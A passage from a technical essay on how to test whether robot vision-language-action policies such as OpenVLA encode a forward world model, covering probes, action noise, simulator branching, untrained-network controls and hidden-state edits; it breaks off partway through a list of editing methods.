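The probes beat the baseline in all 16 cases, and in most of them the confidence intervals did not overlap. Scores rose with the horizon because most of the change from one step to the next is noise. They improved little beyond 30 steps and fell after about 100. The middle layers gave the best predictions, and nonlinear probes never did significantly better than linear ones.

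Molinari and colleagues then repeated the test on other versions of the model. In an early checkpoint, the current embedding sometimes predicted the change better than the activations did. In versions fine-tuned on the LIBERO suites, the activations' advantage was smaller than in the main model. They concluded that OpenVLA "encodes an internal world model", that this world model emerges as training progresses, and that broad pretraining matters more for it than narrow fine-tuning.

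The measurements show that the hidden states contain readable information about how the scene will change, and more of it than a probe can extract from the averaged embedding. They don't establish that OpenVLA has a world model in the sense that matters here, because such a model has to predict what different actions would lead to, and the test doesn't include actions. The paper's theoretical argument also omits actions as an input, treating the next embedding as a function of the current one, e(t + 1) = F(e(t)), with the policy held fixed. If the episodes were LIBERO's recorded demonstrations, as the description of the data suggests, the changes resulted from the demonstrators' actions rather than OpenVLA's.

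The baseline is also weaker than it looks, because averaging the embedding blurs the layout of the scene before the probe is applied. The language model's layers can combine different parts of the image before averaging, for instance to represent how far the gripper is from the cup, and this information survives the averaging. The activations may therefore beat the baseline because they describe the present better. In 12 of the 16 cases, the probe that beat the baseline also had more inputs, since it used both the activations and the embedding. Probes on an untrained copy of the language model would help to explain the advantage. If they beat the baseline by a similar margin, the advantage would not come from what OpenVLA had learned.

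Molinari and colleagues tested their probes against shuffled labels, using 100 shuffles per probe, and all 123 probes with a positive R² passed. This rules out chance, but a probe that had only learned how LIBERO episodes usually unfold would also pass.

Each checkpoint of the model has its own embeddings, so the probes for different checkpoints had different targets and their scores are not strictly comparable. The weaker result after fine-tuning counts somewhat against the idea that the policy relies on these predictions, since the fine-tuned checkpoints are the ones trained to do the LIBERO tasks.

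*Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes a follow-up that would train a separate predictive model on embeddings from a VLA's frozen vision encoder. It would treat success as a sign that VLAs carry an implicit model of the world's dynamics. However, success would show only that the encoder's embeddings keep enough information for the separate model to make predictions, leaving open whether the VLA itself makes them.

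### What on-policy recordings cannot separate

The missing action is not something that a larger dataset of the same kind would fix. Suppose a policy without randomness chooses the action μ(h) whenever its history is h, and write f(h, a) for the observation that follows action a. (Chance events in the world would add noise without changing the argument.) In every on-policy recording, the next observation is

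f(h, μ(h)) = g(h).

The function g forecasts future observations without taking the action as input, but its predictions match those of the forward model f on every recording. More on-policy data or a better probe therefore cannot show which of the two functions the hidden states reflect.

A probe might predict future observations from a policy's hidden states even if the policy makes no forecast. By the time the policy outputs an action, its hidden states must encode that action in some form. In OpenVLA-OFT, for instance, the last layer's hidden states determine the whole chunk of actions. A probe trained on them can itself learn that a command to move right leads to an image with the arm further right. The probe would then contain the forward model, and the policy would need only a direct mapping from images to commands. Predictions of joint positions are especially prone to this problem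 because joint positions follow so closely from the command.

### Adding noise to the executed actions

Random noise breaks the tie between f and g. After the policy has chosen its action, software adds a random amount ε, and the robot executes μ(h) + ε. If ε is small and stands for a single quantity, such as a few extra millimetres of push, the next observation is roughly

f(h, μ(h) + ε) ≈ g(h) + s(h) × ε,

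where s(h) is how much the observation changes per unit of extra action. A forecast can supply g(h) but misses the other term, because nothing in the history reveals ε. A forward model that receives the executed action can predict both.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the noise lengthens or shortens each push by about 1 cm (one standard deviation), and that a forecast of the cup's final position is off by about 2 cm for unrelated reasons. After 400 pushes with independent noise, a researcher can estimate s by fitting a line to the forecast's errors as a function of ε. The standard error is 2 / (1 × √400) = 0.1 cm of cup movement per centimetre of push. If the cup moves 1 cm further for each extra centimetre of push, that effect is ten times the standard error. The precision depends on the number of independent noise draws, so a thousand frames from one push count as only one draw.

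The noise must not depend on anything in the scene, and the log must record the action the robot executed. If the controller cuts off commands near the arm's limits, the effective noise depends on the arm's position. A policy such as π0, which starts each action chunk from random noise, already varies its actions a little. But it may vary them least where all the demonstrations agreed, which is often where forecast and forward model are hardest to separate.

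The software adds the noise ε after the network has finished, so the saved hidden states cannot reflect it. To use the noisy recordings, the researcher has to supply the executed action, either to the probe alongside the hidden state or to the policy's network in place of the action it output.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave the probe the action chunk as an input. They ran OpenVLA-OFT on a LIBERO task with two mugs and two plates and saved the simulator's state at regular intervals. They restored the simulator to 404 of these states and, from each one, tried 32 different eight-step chunks, the policy's own and 31 smooth variations on it. Probes then had to predict how each mug's position changed in episodes not used to train them.

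| What the linear probe received | R² across the mugs' coordinates |
|---|---|
| Hidden state only | 0.66 to 0.91 |
| Hidden state and chunk, with the chunk having the same effect everywhere | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Hidden state and chunk, with the chunk's effect depending on the hidden state | 0.90 to 0.98 |

The top row shows how serious the confound is. That probe had no information about which of the 32 chunks the robot had executed, yet it still explained most of the mugs' movement. This happens because, as Jeong and colleagues point out, the policy's own chunk is a function of the hidden state. The other 31 were variations on that chunk, so the hidden state reveals roughly what the robot did.

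They conclude from the bottom row that the hidden states encode "what an action will do to the objects", which is a stronger reading than the result requires. The probe's fitted weights multiply the hidden state by a summary of the chunk, so the probe itself computes the outcome from the action. The hidden state might contribute little more than whether the gripper is holding the mug, since the mug moves with the gripper when held and mostly stays put otherwise. Lu and colleagues had already found that OpenVLA's hidden states reveal whether the robot is holding a bowl. A probe that combined the same chunks with the vision encoder's features would show whether the policy's later layers add anything.

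Still, this design is clearly better than probing ordinary recordings. It measures the effect of each action in each state, and it can show whether the hidden states contain the information about the scene that a forward model would need.

### Shortcuts through task and time

In LIBERO, as in many benchmarks, episodes of the same task begin with similar layouts and tend to follow a similar course. A probe that decodes the task and how far the episode has progressed can therefore predict the average change at that stage without using anything else specific to that episode. This shortcut is realistic because *Progress Probes* (2026), a run-time monitoring method, reads progress from a VLA's activations.

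*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) points out that R² on recorded data cannot show whether a probe relies on information about how an attempt is going or only on the task and time step. The paper therefore compares pairs of moments matched for task and time step, so that neither can help the probe.

Control tasks approach the problem from the probe's side. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. In a control task, the researcher replaces the real labels with random ones. For language, this might mean giving each distinct word one random part of speech and keeping it the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. The difference

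selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task,

as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes it, is large when the probe's success depends on real structure in the hidden states.

Future cup positions are continuous, so accuracy doesn't apply. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probed language models for geography, shuffled the targets at random and reported 1 − (error on the real task / error on the shuffled task). But shuffling across all the recordings destroys every pattern, including the link with task and time, so it only provides a chance baseline.

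*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers a more useful example. It studied chains of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before answering, and shuffled real labels only among hidden states at the same position in the chain. For a robot, one could shuffle future cup positions among frames from the same task and the same tenth of the episode. This preserves what task and timing predict about the cup's position while removing any information specific to the frame. If the probe's R² were 0.60 with real labels and 0.45 with shuffled ones (invented numbers), task and timing could account for three quarters of the R² obtained with real labels.

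A high score on a control task doesn't prove that a probe is too powerful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that other evidence suggested was learning very little by itself. The probe still reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. The hidden states probably identified each word so clearly that even a weak probe could look up its random label. A high control score does show that the probe could have succeeded just by recognizing its inputs, which is usually the worry with robot episodes.

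Predicting success or failure raises a similar difficulty, because the cause of the outcome may already be visible. If the gripper has just missed the cup, a feature for "missed" will predict failure very well but describe only the present. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) looked for features associated with success and failure by training a sparse autoencoder on activations from 500 task attempts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few active features, here at most 64 out of 2,048, in the hope that each will have a recognisable meaning. This can make a hidden state easier to interpret, but separating present from future still requires the same comparisons as with any other probe.

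### Useful later, by design or by accident

Even if the hidden state passes all these checks and does contain information about the future, that information could still be there by accident. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu and colleagues (2024) contrasted two reasons why a language model's hidden states might predict words several places ahead. In "pre-caching", the network computes something now because it will help predict a later word. In the "breadcrumbs" explanation, the features that help most with the next word also happen to help with later ones. They trained models in a "myopic" way, so that errors on later words could not shape earlier hidden states, and compared them with ordinary models. They found little pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2, but more in larger ones.

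Later work suggests that each explanation holds in some cases. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that in Google's Gemma 2 language model, pre-cached features contributed less to predicting later words than immediately useful features did, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the better explanation depends on the task. Models trained to find paths encoded a good deal about upcoming steps, while models trained on text from a simple grammar encoded mainly the next few words.

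OpenVLA is an unusually clear case because it carries nothing over from one control step to the next, so training could not have encouraged it to store information for a later step. If its hidden states predict the camera image a second from now, that information either helps choose the current action or is a by-product. Encoding a plan to move right is enough to produce such a by-product, since the plan determines the current command and also predicts where the arm will be.

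Training a policy to output actions in chunks further encourages it to predict future observations, because the last action in a chunk should suit the scene at the time it is carried out. *AdaPolicy* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2026) strengthened this incentive by training a policy to use one internal state to also predict the following chunk. In a simulated block-stacking task, a linear probe on that state predicted the block's future position in the image with an average error of 9.45 pixels, compared with 15.76 for the same policy without the extra training. The difference was largest 48 steps ahead (9.44 against 17.62 pixels). On another set of tasks, the corresponding state in the ordinary policy was almost a copy of the current input, with a cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction).

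Yang and colleagues split the data by episode and removed stretches in which the object stood still, so that a probe could not score well by copying the object's current position. They also fed the network pure noise in place of the partly formed action chunk, to keep the probe from reading the action off the input. But the noise and the observation together determine the chunk that the policy goes on to generate, so the probed state may still reflect part of that chunk. Because the test used no substitute actions, it cannot show whether the decoded position depends on the action or only forecasts where the block goes when the policy behaves as usual. The extra training made the block's future position much easier to decode and raised the success rate from 67.8% to 81.2% across 50 MetaWorld tasks.

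Information that is easy to read from a policy's hidden states may still have little influence on the robot's actions. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a study of three robot policies, instructions could be distinguished from hidden states with 99.3% accuracy, yet the policies succeeded about as often with no instruction. Finding out whether a policy uses a prediction requires editing its hidden states.

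### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A researcher records a policy without randomness as it pushes cups, always under the same instruction, and trains three probes to predict the cup's position half a second later. On unseen episodes they score as follows:

| Probe input | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Current image | 80% |
| Hidden state | 84% |
| Current image and executed action | 90% |

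The hidden state closes (84 − 80) / (90 − 80) = 40% of the gap between the scores for the image alone and the image with the action. If the hidden state's advantage over the image alone holds up when the researcher resamples whole episodes, then something about the cup's future is easier to read from the hidden state than from the image. An error of two points either way in the hidden state's score would put the share anywhere from 20% to 60%.

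If the policy receives only the image and a fixed instruction, the image determines the action. A perfect probe on the image could work out the action and do at least as well as the probe that receives both the image and the action. The ten-point gap therefore measures how hard it is for this particular probe to compute the action from the image. The hidden state may close 40% of that gap only because the action is easier to read from it than from the image, as one would expect in any policy that is about to output the action.

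To check this, the researcher can use a separate probe to read the chosen action from the hidden state, then predict the cup's position again from the current image and that decoded action. If the score is again 84%, the partly readable action explains the whole advantage, without any need to assume that the policy predicts anything. If the score stays near 80%, the hidden state must contain something else, perhaps a more exact estimate of where the cup is now or a forecast of where it will be.

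Neither result would show that the policy's network can predict the effect of a different push. To test this, the researcher could add noise to the executed actions and feed the noisy actions into the network. If the network contains a forward model that uses this input, the decoded cup position should shift by the right amount in the right direction.

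## Substituting actions the policy did not choose

Noise changes an executed action only slightly. In a simulator, a researcher can replace the action altogether, then return to the same state and try another. The cup, the gripper and the camera image start out identical each time, so any difference in what follows comes from the action.

### Branching from a saved state

1. Save the simulator's complete state, including velocities, the arm controller's internal variables and the random seed. As a check, run one action twice. If the outcomes differ, something is missing from the saved state.
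2. Choose several actions, such as a push to the right, a push to the left and a lift. Run each one in its own simulator branch and record where the cup ends up.
3. Give the policy the observation from the saved state and insert each action into its network in turn, as extra tokens in OpenVLA or as a nearly noise-free chunk in π0. In π0.7, the input for committed actions is a ready-made place for a substitute.
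4. For each action, read a predicted cup position from the hidden states, using a probe trained on other saved states.
5. Compare each prediction with the outcome of the branch that ran the same action.

The hidden states in step 4 have to come from after the action has entered the network. Branching could therefore test for the world model that Molinari and colleagues attributed to OpenVLA, but only at action-token positions.

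Jeong and colleagues ran the simulator part of this experiment but gave the action chunks to the probe. Inserting each chunk into the policy's network instead allows the network to compute the outcome.

### The matching score

Suppose the researcher runs K branches from each saved state. A simple summary is

matching score = share of predictions that lie closer to their own branch's outcome than to any other branch's outcome.

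The chance level is 1/K. An action-free forecast gives the same prediction for every branch, and that prediction is closest to only one of the K outcomes. With four branches it therefore scores 25%, however accurately it predicts the outcome of the action the policy would normally choose. This is the test's main advantage over R² on recorded data, where such a forecast can score almost perfectly.

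The substituted actions must lead to different outcomes. If a lift and a missed push both leave the cup where it was, the researcher should keep only one of them. The outcome should also describe the cup and not the arm. Different commands move the arm differently, so if the outcome included the arm's position, a probe could match every branch using a hidden state that merely stores the command.

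Even a perfect forward model may score below 100%, because the saved state can include facts that the camera image doesn't show, such as whether an opaque cup is full. The branch shows what a push does to this particular cup, while the network can at best predict what a push does to cups that look like it. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) draws the same distinction for cars, between a prediction from the history, which has to average over everything the history doesn't determine, and a true counterfactual, which also uses what happened in that particular episode.

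To test whether a score is better than chance, the researcher can repeatedly shuffle the predictions among the branches of each saved state, recomputing the score each time. Shuffling keeps the scenes and the set of outcomes the same and breaks only the link between action and prediction. For the margin of error, each saved state counts as one observation because its branches share a scene.

A more lenient score can be used when one branch succeeded and the other failed. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much closer each prediction is to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. Its "pair-ranking accuracy" is the share of pairs in which this margin is larger for the successful action's prediction than for the failed action's, with chance at 50%. A system can rank a pair correctly even when both predictions look like successes, so a correct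 ranking shows that the predictions responded to the actions in the right direction, but not that they were correct.

### On a real robot

Nobody can restore a real table exactly. Xu and colleagues came as close as they could by executing altered movements on a Franka arm from the same starting layout as the originals. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) avoids repetition altogether. Its robots execute each movement once, with random noise added to the action, and the method averages

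(noise feature − its expected value) × image feature

over all the recordings. A noise feature might be the total extra push, and an image feature might be a change in one part of the image's encoding. Anything that the scene alone determines averages out to zero, because the noise doesn't depend on the scene. What remains is the covariance between action and outcome within a scene.

A researcher could compute this average for the recorded outcomes and for a policy's decoded predictions, then compare the two. Suppose the predictions showed the cup moving left whenever the real cup moved right. Across all recordings, predicted and real positions might have the same distribution, but the covariances would have opposite signs.

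The paper also checked where in the image the signal came from. In regions that the arm, a cube or a shadow crossed, the signal was 1.6 to 2.2 times as strong as when the noise was paired with videos at random. On the static table, it stayed at chance. Since the arm accounts for some of the signal, a test of predicted effects should use features of the object alone.

### The interaction between scene and action

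A hidden state might store the scene and the action without combining them. A powerful probe could then compute the outcome from the two, and the researcher would wrongly credit the policy with predicting it. To avoid this, the researcher can use a probe too weak to do that computation and test it on an outcome that requires it.

Suppose the gripper is to the left or right of a cup and pushes left or right. The cup moves only if the gripper pushes towards it.

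| Gripper's side | Push | Does the cup move? | Cup's displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | Yes (1) | +1 |
| Left | Left | No (0) | 0 |
| Right | Left | Yes (1) | −1 |
| Right | Right | No (0) | 0 |

Write −1 for left and +1 for right. Then

cup moves = (1 − side × direction) / 2.

This is an exclusive-or, because the cup moves if exactly one of the two numbers is +1. Suppose all four cases are equally common and the hidden state contains one number for the gripper's side and another for the direction. The cup then moves in half the cases for each side and half the cases for each direction. Neither number is correlated with whether the cup moves, so the best linear regression always predicts 0.5 and explains none of the variance.

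A linear threshold does little better. It predicts "moves" when b + u × side + v × direction is positive, for some fixed b, u and v. This expression sums to 2b over the two cases in which the cup moves, because the other terms cancel, and also to 2b over the two cases in which it stays still. To get all four cases right, the first sum would have to be positive and the second zero or negative, which is impossible because they are equal. The best threshold gets three of the four right, so accuracy has to exceed 75%, not just 50%, to count as evidence.

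The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of probe. The last column of the table looks like a natural target, but

displacement = (direction − side) / 2,

which is linear. A linear probe on the two separate numbers would predict the displacement perfectly, even though the hidden state had combined nothing. A researcher who decoded the cup's position, as most probing studies do, could get a perfect score here from mere storage.

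In general, a linear probe on separate codes can only add something that depends on the scene to something that depends on the action. If the researcher runs every action from every saved state, the part of the outcome beyond its reach is

interaction = outcome − average for that scene − average for that action + overall average.

The interaction is zero in all four cases for the displacement, but it accounts for all the variance in whether the cup moves. In a realistic scene, it will usually account for only part of the variance in the cup's position, since a push can fall short or catch the cup off centre. The researcher can score the probe on the interaction alone.

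A small nonlinear probe can compute the interaction even if the policy doesn't, and so can a probe that multiplies the hidden state by the action, as Jeong and colleagues' best probe did. On-policy recordings don't help, because a competent policy nearly always pushes towards the cup, so the two of the four cases in which it doesn't are rare.

### Why an untrained network can pass

If a linear probe succeeds at the exclusive-or, something in the network has combined the scene with the action. But a network can do that without having learned anything. Many networks are built from units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Take one such unit with arbitrary weights:

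unit = max(0, side + 0.5 × direction).

Its output is 1.5 if side and direction are both +1, 0.5 if only the side is, and 0 in the other two cases. Now

cup moves = 1.5 − 2 × unit + side + 0.5 × direction

holds in all four cases. A linear probe that reads the side, the direction and this one unit is right every time. Almost any other weights would have worked as well, so long as neither was zero.

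The experiment therefore has to include the same test on an untrained copy of the policy. A real network has thousands of such units responding to everything in the image, and a probe has to find the relevant combination from limited, noisy data. Training may make the interaction much easier to find, and the evidence is how much better the probe does on the trained policy than on the untrained copy. The comparison is fair only if both probes have the same number of training examples. It also needs several untrained copies with different random weights, because a single one could be unusually good or bad.

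Even if the probe does better on the trained policy than on the untrained copies, it may be decoding how typical the inserted action is instead of the action's effect. A policy trained on demonstrations learns which actions are typical in which scenes, so typicality, like the effect, depends on both scene and action. If the demonstrators always pushed towards the cup, the typical actions are also the ones that move it. Changing the instruction can separate typicality from effect. With the gripper on the right, a push to the left moves the cup just as far under "push the cup right" as under "push the cup left", but it is typical only under the second instruction. If the decoded effect changes with the instruction while the scene and action stay the same, the probe is probably reading typicality.

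### Systems that output their predictions

World models that take an action and generate video need no probe, and researchers have measured for some years how their output depends on the action. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) provides an early measure. It trained a model on 30,000 hours of platform-game video. The videos had no record of the players' key presses, so part of the system inferred which of eight "latent actions" linked each pair of frames.

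Their controllability score compares the real frame with two generated ones, using the inferred actions for the first and random actions for the second:

ΔPSNR = PSNR(real, generated with inferred actions) − PSNR(real, generated with random actions).

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, expresses the similarity of two images in decibels, so for a single frame the difference is

ΔPSNR = 10 × log₁₀(squared error with random actions / squared error with inferred actions).

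A score of 0 means the random actions did no worse, and a score of 3 means they doubled the error. Bruce and colleagues reported the score for the fourth frame.

A system can generate more accurate images while depending less on the action. *Inter-environmental world modeling for continuous and compositional dynamics* (2025) compared its method with an open-source version of Genie on a set of simple games. Genie's images were slightly closer to the real ones (21.16 against 20.82 decibels), but its ΔPSNR was lower (0.78 against 1.13). This means that random actions increased the error by about 20% for Genie and about 30% for the other method.

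ΔPSNR shows that the action affects the generated frame, but not that the system predicts the right effect. It doesn't compare the frame generated under a random action with what that action would really have done, so a system that produced meaningless frames for every unfamiliar action would score well. Genie also infers its latent actions from frames that include the one it has to predict, so they can carry information about anything that changed, such as an enemy's movement, along with what the player did.

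Information about the outcome can leak in other ways. Researchers often train video generators by adding noise to the recorded future and having the network remove it. *Learning What Actions Change* points out that the prediction can then match the recording even if the network ignores the action, because the noisy input already contains information about that future. The paper therefore starts its predictions from pure noise, and a substitution test on DreamZero or any other policy that generates video should do the same. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) describes a similar shortcut in models that predict encodings instead of images. If the input to the encoder that supplies the target includes the action's effect, the predictor may match the target without using the action.

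### How well robot world models follow actions

Robot world models are candidates for the positive control, so their failures matter for testing policies. Many learn mainly from successful demonstrations, and the most consistent finding is that they predict success too often.

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 model configurations on actions altered to fail, for instance by weakening the grip or releasing the object early. The six configurations that took motor commands as input showed the failure in only 12.8% to 48.7% of cases. Larger size didn't help NVIDIA's DreamDojo, which showed 48.7% of failures with two billion weights and 12.8% with 14 billion. Further training on demonstrations from one humanoid robot raised the smaller version's task completion from 14% to 92%, but lowered the share of failures it showed from 48.7% to 23.1%.

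These percentages should be read with caution. The larger DreamDojo completed only 18% of tasks when given good actions, yet when it was given bad ones, nearly nine in ten of its videos counted as successes. Part of the failure score probably reflects how little the video changed, whether or not it showed a success. The benchmark also assumes that the altered actions would fail. Xu and colleagues applied the same types of alteration at a range of strengths in LIBERO and ran the altered actions in the simulator. In their main evaluation, 1,196 of 1,680 altered attempts still succeeded. Mild alterations account for some of these successes, but the result shows that one has to run the altered actions before deciding what the right prediction is.

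Xu and colleagues used these verified outcomes to test Cosmos Policy, which is both a policy and a world model. It outputs actions, future images and a value that estimates success. AUROC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Version of Cosmos Policy | Mean value, failing actions | Mean value, successful counterparts | AUROC | Tasks completed |
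|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 0.601 | 0.603 | 0.497 | 98.4% |
| Further trained on the original data | 0.602 | 0.605 | 0.495 | 96.4% |
| Further trained with altered actions added | 0.300 | 0.582 | 0.743 | 94.8% |

The released policy completed nearly every task, although its values did not distinguish actions that would work from actions that would fail. Training on the altered actions improved the values a good deal but did not make the robot more successful. A policy can evidently perform well without a usable estimate of what other actions would lead to. The hidden states might still contain information that the value output doesn't use, which is a reason to test them directly.

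The kind of failure used in training also mattered. With the same number of failures in each set, training on altered versions of successful attempts produced a gap of 0.124 between successful and failing actions, while training on the policy's own fresh failures produced a gap of only 0.014. Each altered attempt starts the same way as a successful one, so it shows what a different action does from the same point. Xu and colleagues caution that the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing.

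A repeat of the test used a real cup and a video model called Ctrl-World. A prediction counted as success-like if it was closer to an image of success in a network's encoding. The model trained only on successes produced success-like predictions for all 15 failing movements, and the model trained on verified failures did so for six. Pair-ranking accuracy rose from 66.7% (10 of 15 pairs) to 100%, though coin tosses would get at least 10 pairs right about 15% of the time. The criterion for success-like predictions was also generous, since 13 of the 15 predictions made by the model before either kind of further training met it, while human raters counted eight as successes.

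Models also often predict that an object will move when nothing touches it. *WorldSimProbe* (Co, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-source models on more than 18,000 cases from three simulators. In some cases, the image suggested contact, but the researchers had altered the action so that none occurred. On average, the models correctly kept the object still in only 38.6% of these cases, compared with 75.0% when the object was not involved in the action. This is close to the exclusive-or test, because the image alone doesn't determine the outcome. *PrimeSim* (2026), a newer model, reached 85.7% on the full set of no-contact cases in LIBERO, where the best of the six earlier models reached 77.5%.

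When contact did occur, the six models usually generated the wrong kind of interaction. Co and colleagues had a vision-language model sort the generated videos into eight kinds, such as pushing, pulling and knocking over. The six models produced the right kind in 17.7% to 21.8% of cases, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. In LIBERO, PrimeSim scored 37.1%, compared with 25.0% for the best earlier model.

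Models also tend to respond too weakly. In a cube-stacking task, the simulated robot began to fail consistently once the action was off by 0.05 units. The model LingBot-VA did not show consistent failure until the error reached 0.374 units, and Cosmos-3-Nano did not until 1.78, about 36 times the true threshold. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *WorldFailBench* when they changed the scene instead of the action, for instance by moving an object until a policy started to fail. Across seven world models in one simulator, 95.2% of the predicted changes in success rate were smaller than the real ones.

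Such errors limit the use of these systems as positive controls. A system that predicts the arm correctly but the cup incorrectly can show that a test detects sensitivity to the action, but not that the test detects a forward model of the cup.

### Actions outside the training data

The network may never have encountered the substituted action in training, or at least not in that scene. Its response may then be meaningless, so a wrong prediction doesn't show that the network lacks a forward model for ordinary actions.

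World models get worse as actions become less familiar. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the arm's path in generated videos with its path in the simulator. The actions were either expert demonstrations or four kinds of substitute: small changes to expert actions, expert actions from a different starting state, a learned policy's actions, and samples from everything the arm could feasibly do. In all six models trained on expert data, substitutes increased the path error by the equivalent of 1 to 3.5 cm. More of the videos also broke down visually. Co and colleagues replayed movements from one task in another task's scene, and accuracy declined as the movements became less like those usual for that scene.

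Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, attribute such errors to gaps in the training data, since the errors concentrate where the data has few examples of a given state and action together. They call one type of error "action-marginalized". Marginalizing over actions means averaging over them, which produces an action-free forecast. A network may therefore behave like a forward model for common actions but like an action-free forecast for rare ones.

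Chen and colleagues reduced the error of all six models by adding substitute actions to the training data. In a smaller experiment on ten tasks, they also trained a model on pairs of videos that began from the same observation but followed different actions, and rewarded it for getting the difference right. This reduced the path error by a further 14%. But the measure covers only the arm, so it provides little evidence about objects.

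The models used for measurement can also fail on unfamiliar actions. Co and colleagues tested an inverse model that estimates actions from video. On flawless simulator videos, its error was 3.1 times as high for an early policy's clumsy movements as for expert ones, and 5.6 times as high for movements taken from another task. A vision-language model used as a judge classified 91.7% of generated videos with unfamiliar actions as following the action, whereas people accepted 42.2%. A probe trained only on familiar actions probably has the same weakness, so its training data should include some of the substituted branches.

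The safest substitutes are actions the policy might plausibly have chosen. π0 produces these when it starts from different noise. With OpenVLA, the researcher can use the token probabilities to calculate how unusual a substitute is, then plot the matching score against that value. Replacing a single token is risky because it can combine a sideways movement with a rotation that never accompanied it in training. Matching the outcomes of actions the network has never encountered is strong evidence of a forward model, but failing to match them is only weak evidence against one.

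### When a model takes its own action as evidence

A prediction can change for the wrong reason even when the action is familiar. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues explain in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) how this happens in networks trained to continue recorded sequences of actions and observations. In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings of the expert that leave out how the expert knew.

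Now the model has to act. It has no information, so it picks box 1 with probability ½. If it then treats this choice like the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in 1 | open 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

It would predict the prize with certainty, and would have done the same for box 2. But the choice was random and says nothing about the boxes. Treating it as an intervention removes the expert's habits from the calculation, and the initial probability stays as it was:

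P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = ½.

The correct prediction is therefore a 50% chance of a prize. Ortega and colleagues call the error a self-delusion and compare the remedy to an efference copy.

Over several steps the error can feed on itself. In a second example, there are five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model tries a machine and loses. Treating its own choice as evidence, it multiplies the odds that this machine is better than any particular other one by

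(0.6 / 0.1) × (0.25 / 0.75) = 2.

Losing has made the model more confident, whereas without the first factor, which describes the expert's habits, the odds fall to a third, as they should. In three sample runs of 20 rounds, the model that made this mistake settled on the wrong machine twice, and in one of those runs it chose the same losing machine 19 times. In three runs with actions treated as interventions, it ended up mostly choosing the best machine.

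Substitution tests are vulnerable to the same error. The human operator in the earlier example could tell which opaque cups were empty, and mostly pushed those. A network trained on these recordings may treat an inserted push as evidence that the cup is empty, and so predict that it will slide, and treat an inserted lift as evidence that the cup is full. Its predictions depend on the action and may even match many of the branches, but part of that dependence reflects what the operator knew about the cups.

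To check whether the network treats an inserted action as evidence about the cup's contents, the researcher can decode those contents as well as the cup's future position. An action cannot change what was in the cup beforehand, so the decoded contents should stay the same whichever action is inserted. If the decoded probability that the cup is empty rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when the researcher inserts a push, the network is using the action as evidence. The simulator should also fill the cups at random, so that the outcomes of the branches don't reproduce the operator's habits.

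The problem disappears when the network receives every input used to choose the action, as *WhatIf* (2026) states for robot world models. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small wherever observations reveal enough about the task. In practice, the network often lacks some of the inputs the policy used. *Learning What Actions Change* acknowledges that the policy collecting its data had a fuller view of the scene than the world model trained on that data. The random noise it added helps because that noise carries no information about the scene.

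Ortega and colleagues propose fixing this by changing the training. The model chooses its own action, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what the right action would have been. Training adjusts the model towards the expert's answer, a step they call "counterfactual teaching", but the sequence continues with the action the model took. Predictions of observations are trained as usual, on what happened next. The model therefore learns from sequences in which its actions were chosen without knowledge of the hidden facts.

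Recorded demonstrations alone cannot supply this training. Once the model's action differs from the demonstrator's, the recording no longer shows what happens next. Switching to another recording that contains the model's action doesn't help, because the hidden facts may be different in that recording. Collecting more demonstrations of the same kind doesn't solve the problem either.

Most robot policies start from such demonstrations, but many then receive further training on their own attempts. According to *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), retraining on the correct distribution of actions removes the delusion, and a model can first learn the general structure of a task from recordings and then correct this error with little extra training. A researcher with copies of a policy from before and after the further training could insert the same push into each and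 check whether the decoded contents of the cup change less in the later copy.

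## Changing hidden states to see whether a prediction is used

A prediction may change correctly with every inserted action and still have no effect on the robot's commands. Suppose one number in a hidden state encodes where the cup is now and another encodes where it will be, but the layers that compute the command multiply the second number by zero. A probe would decode the future position perfectly. Changing the second number while the policy is running would leave the commands the same, showing that the policy doesn't use the prediction.

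A feature's share of a hidden state's variance is also a poor guide to its importance. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced OpenVLA's hidden states at layer 16 with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them. The reconstructions captured 99.9% of the variance, but using them cut OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO from 68% to zero.

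### Three ways to edit a hidden state

Here h is a hidden state, w is the direction that a linear probe has found, and b is the probe's bias, so w·h + b is the decoded future position of the cup. Each of the following edits changes h at one layer, and the rest of the network then computes as usual.

1. Erase the direction. With m as the average of w·h over many recordings, set

   h′ = h − ((w·h − m) / |w|²) × w.

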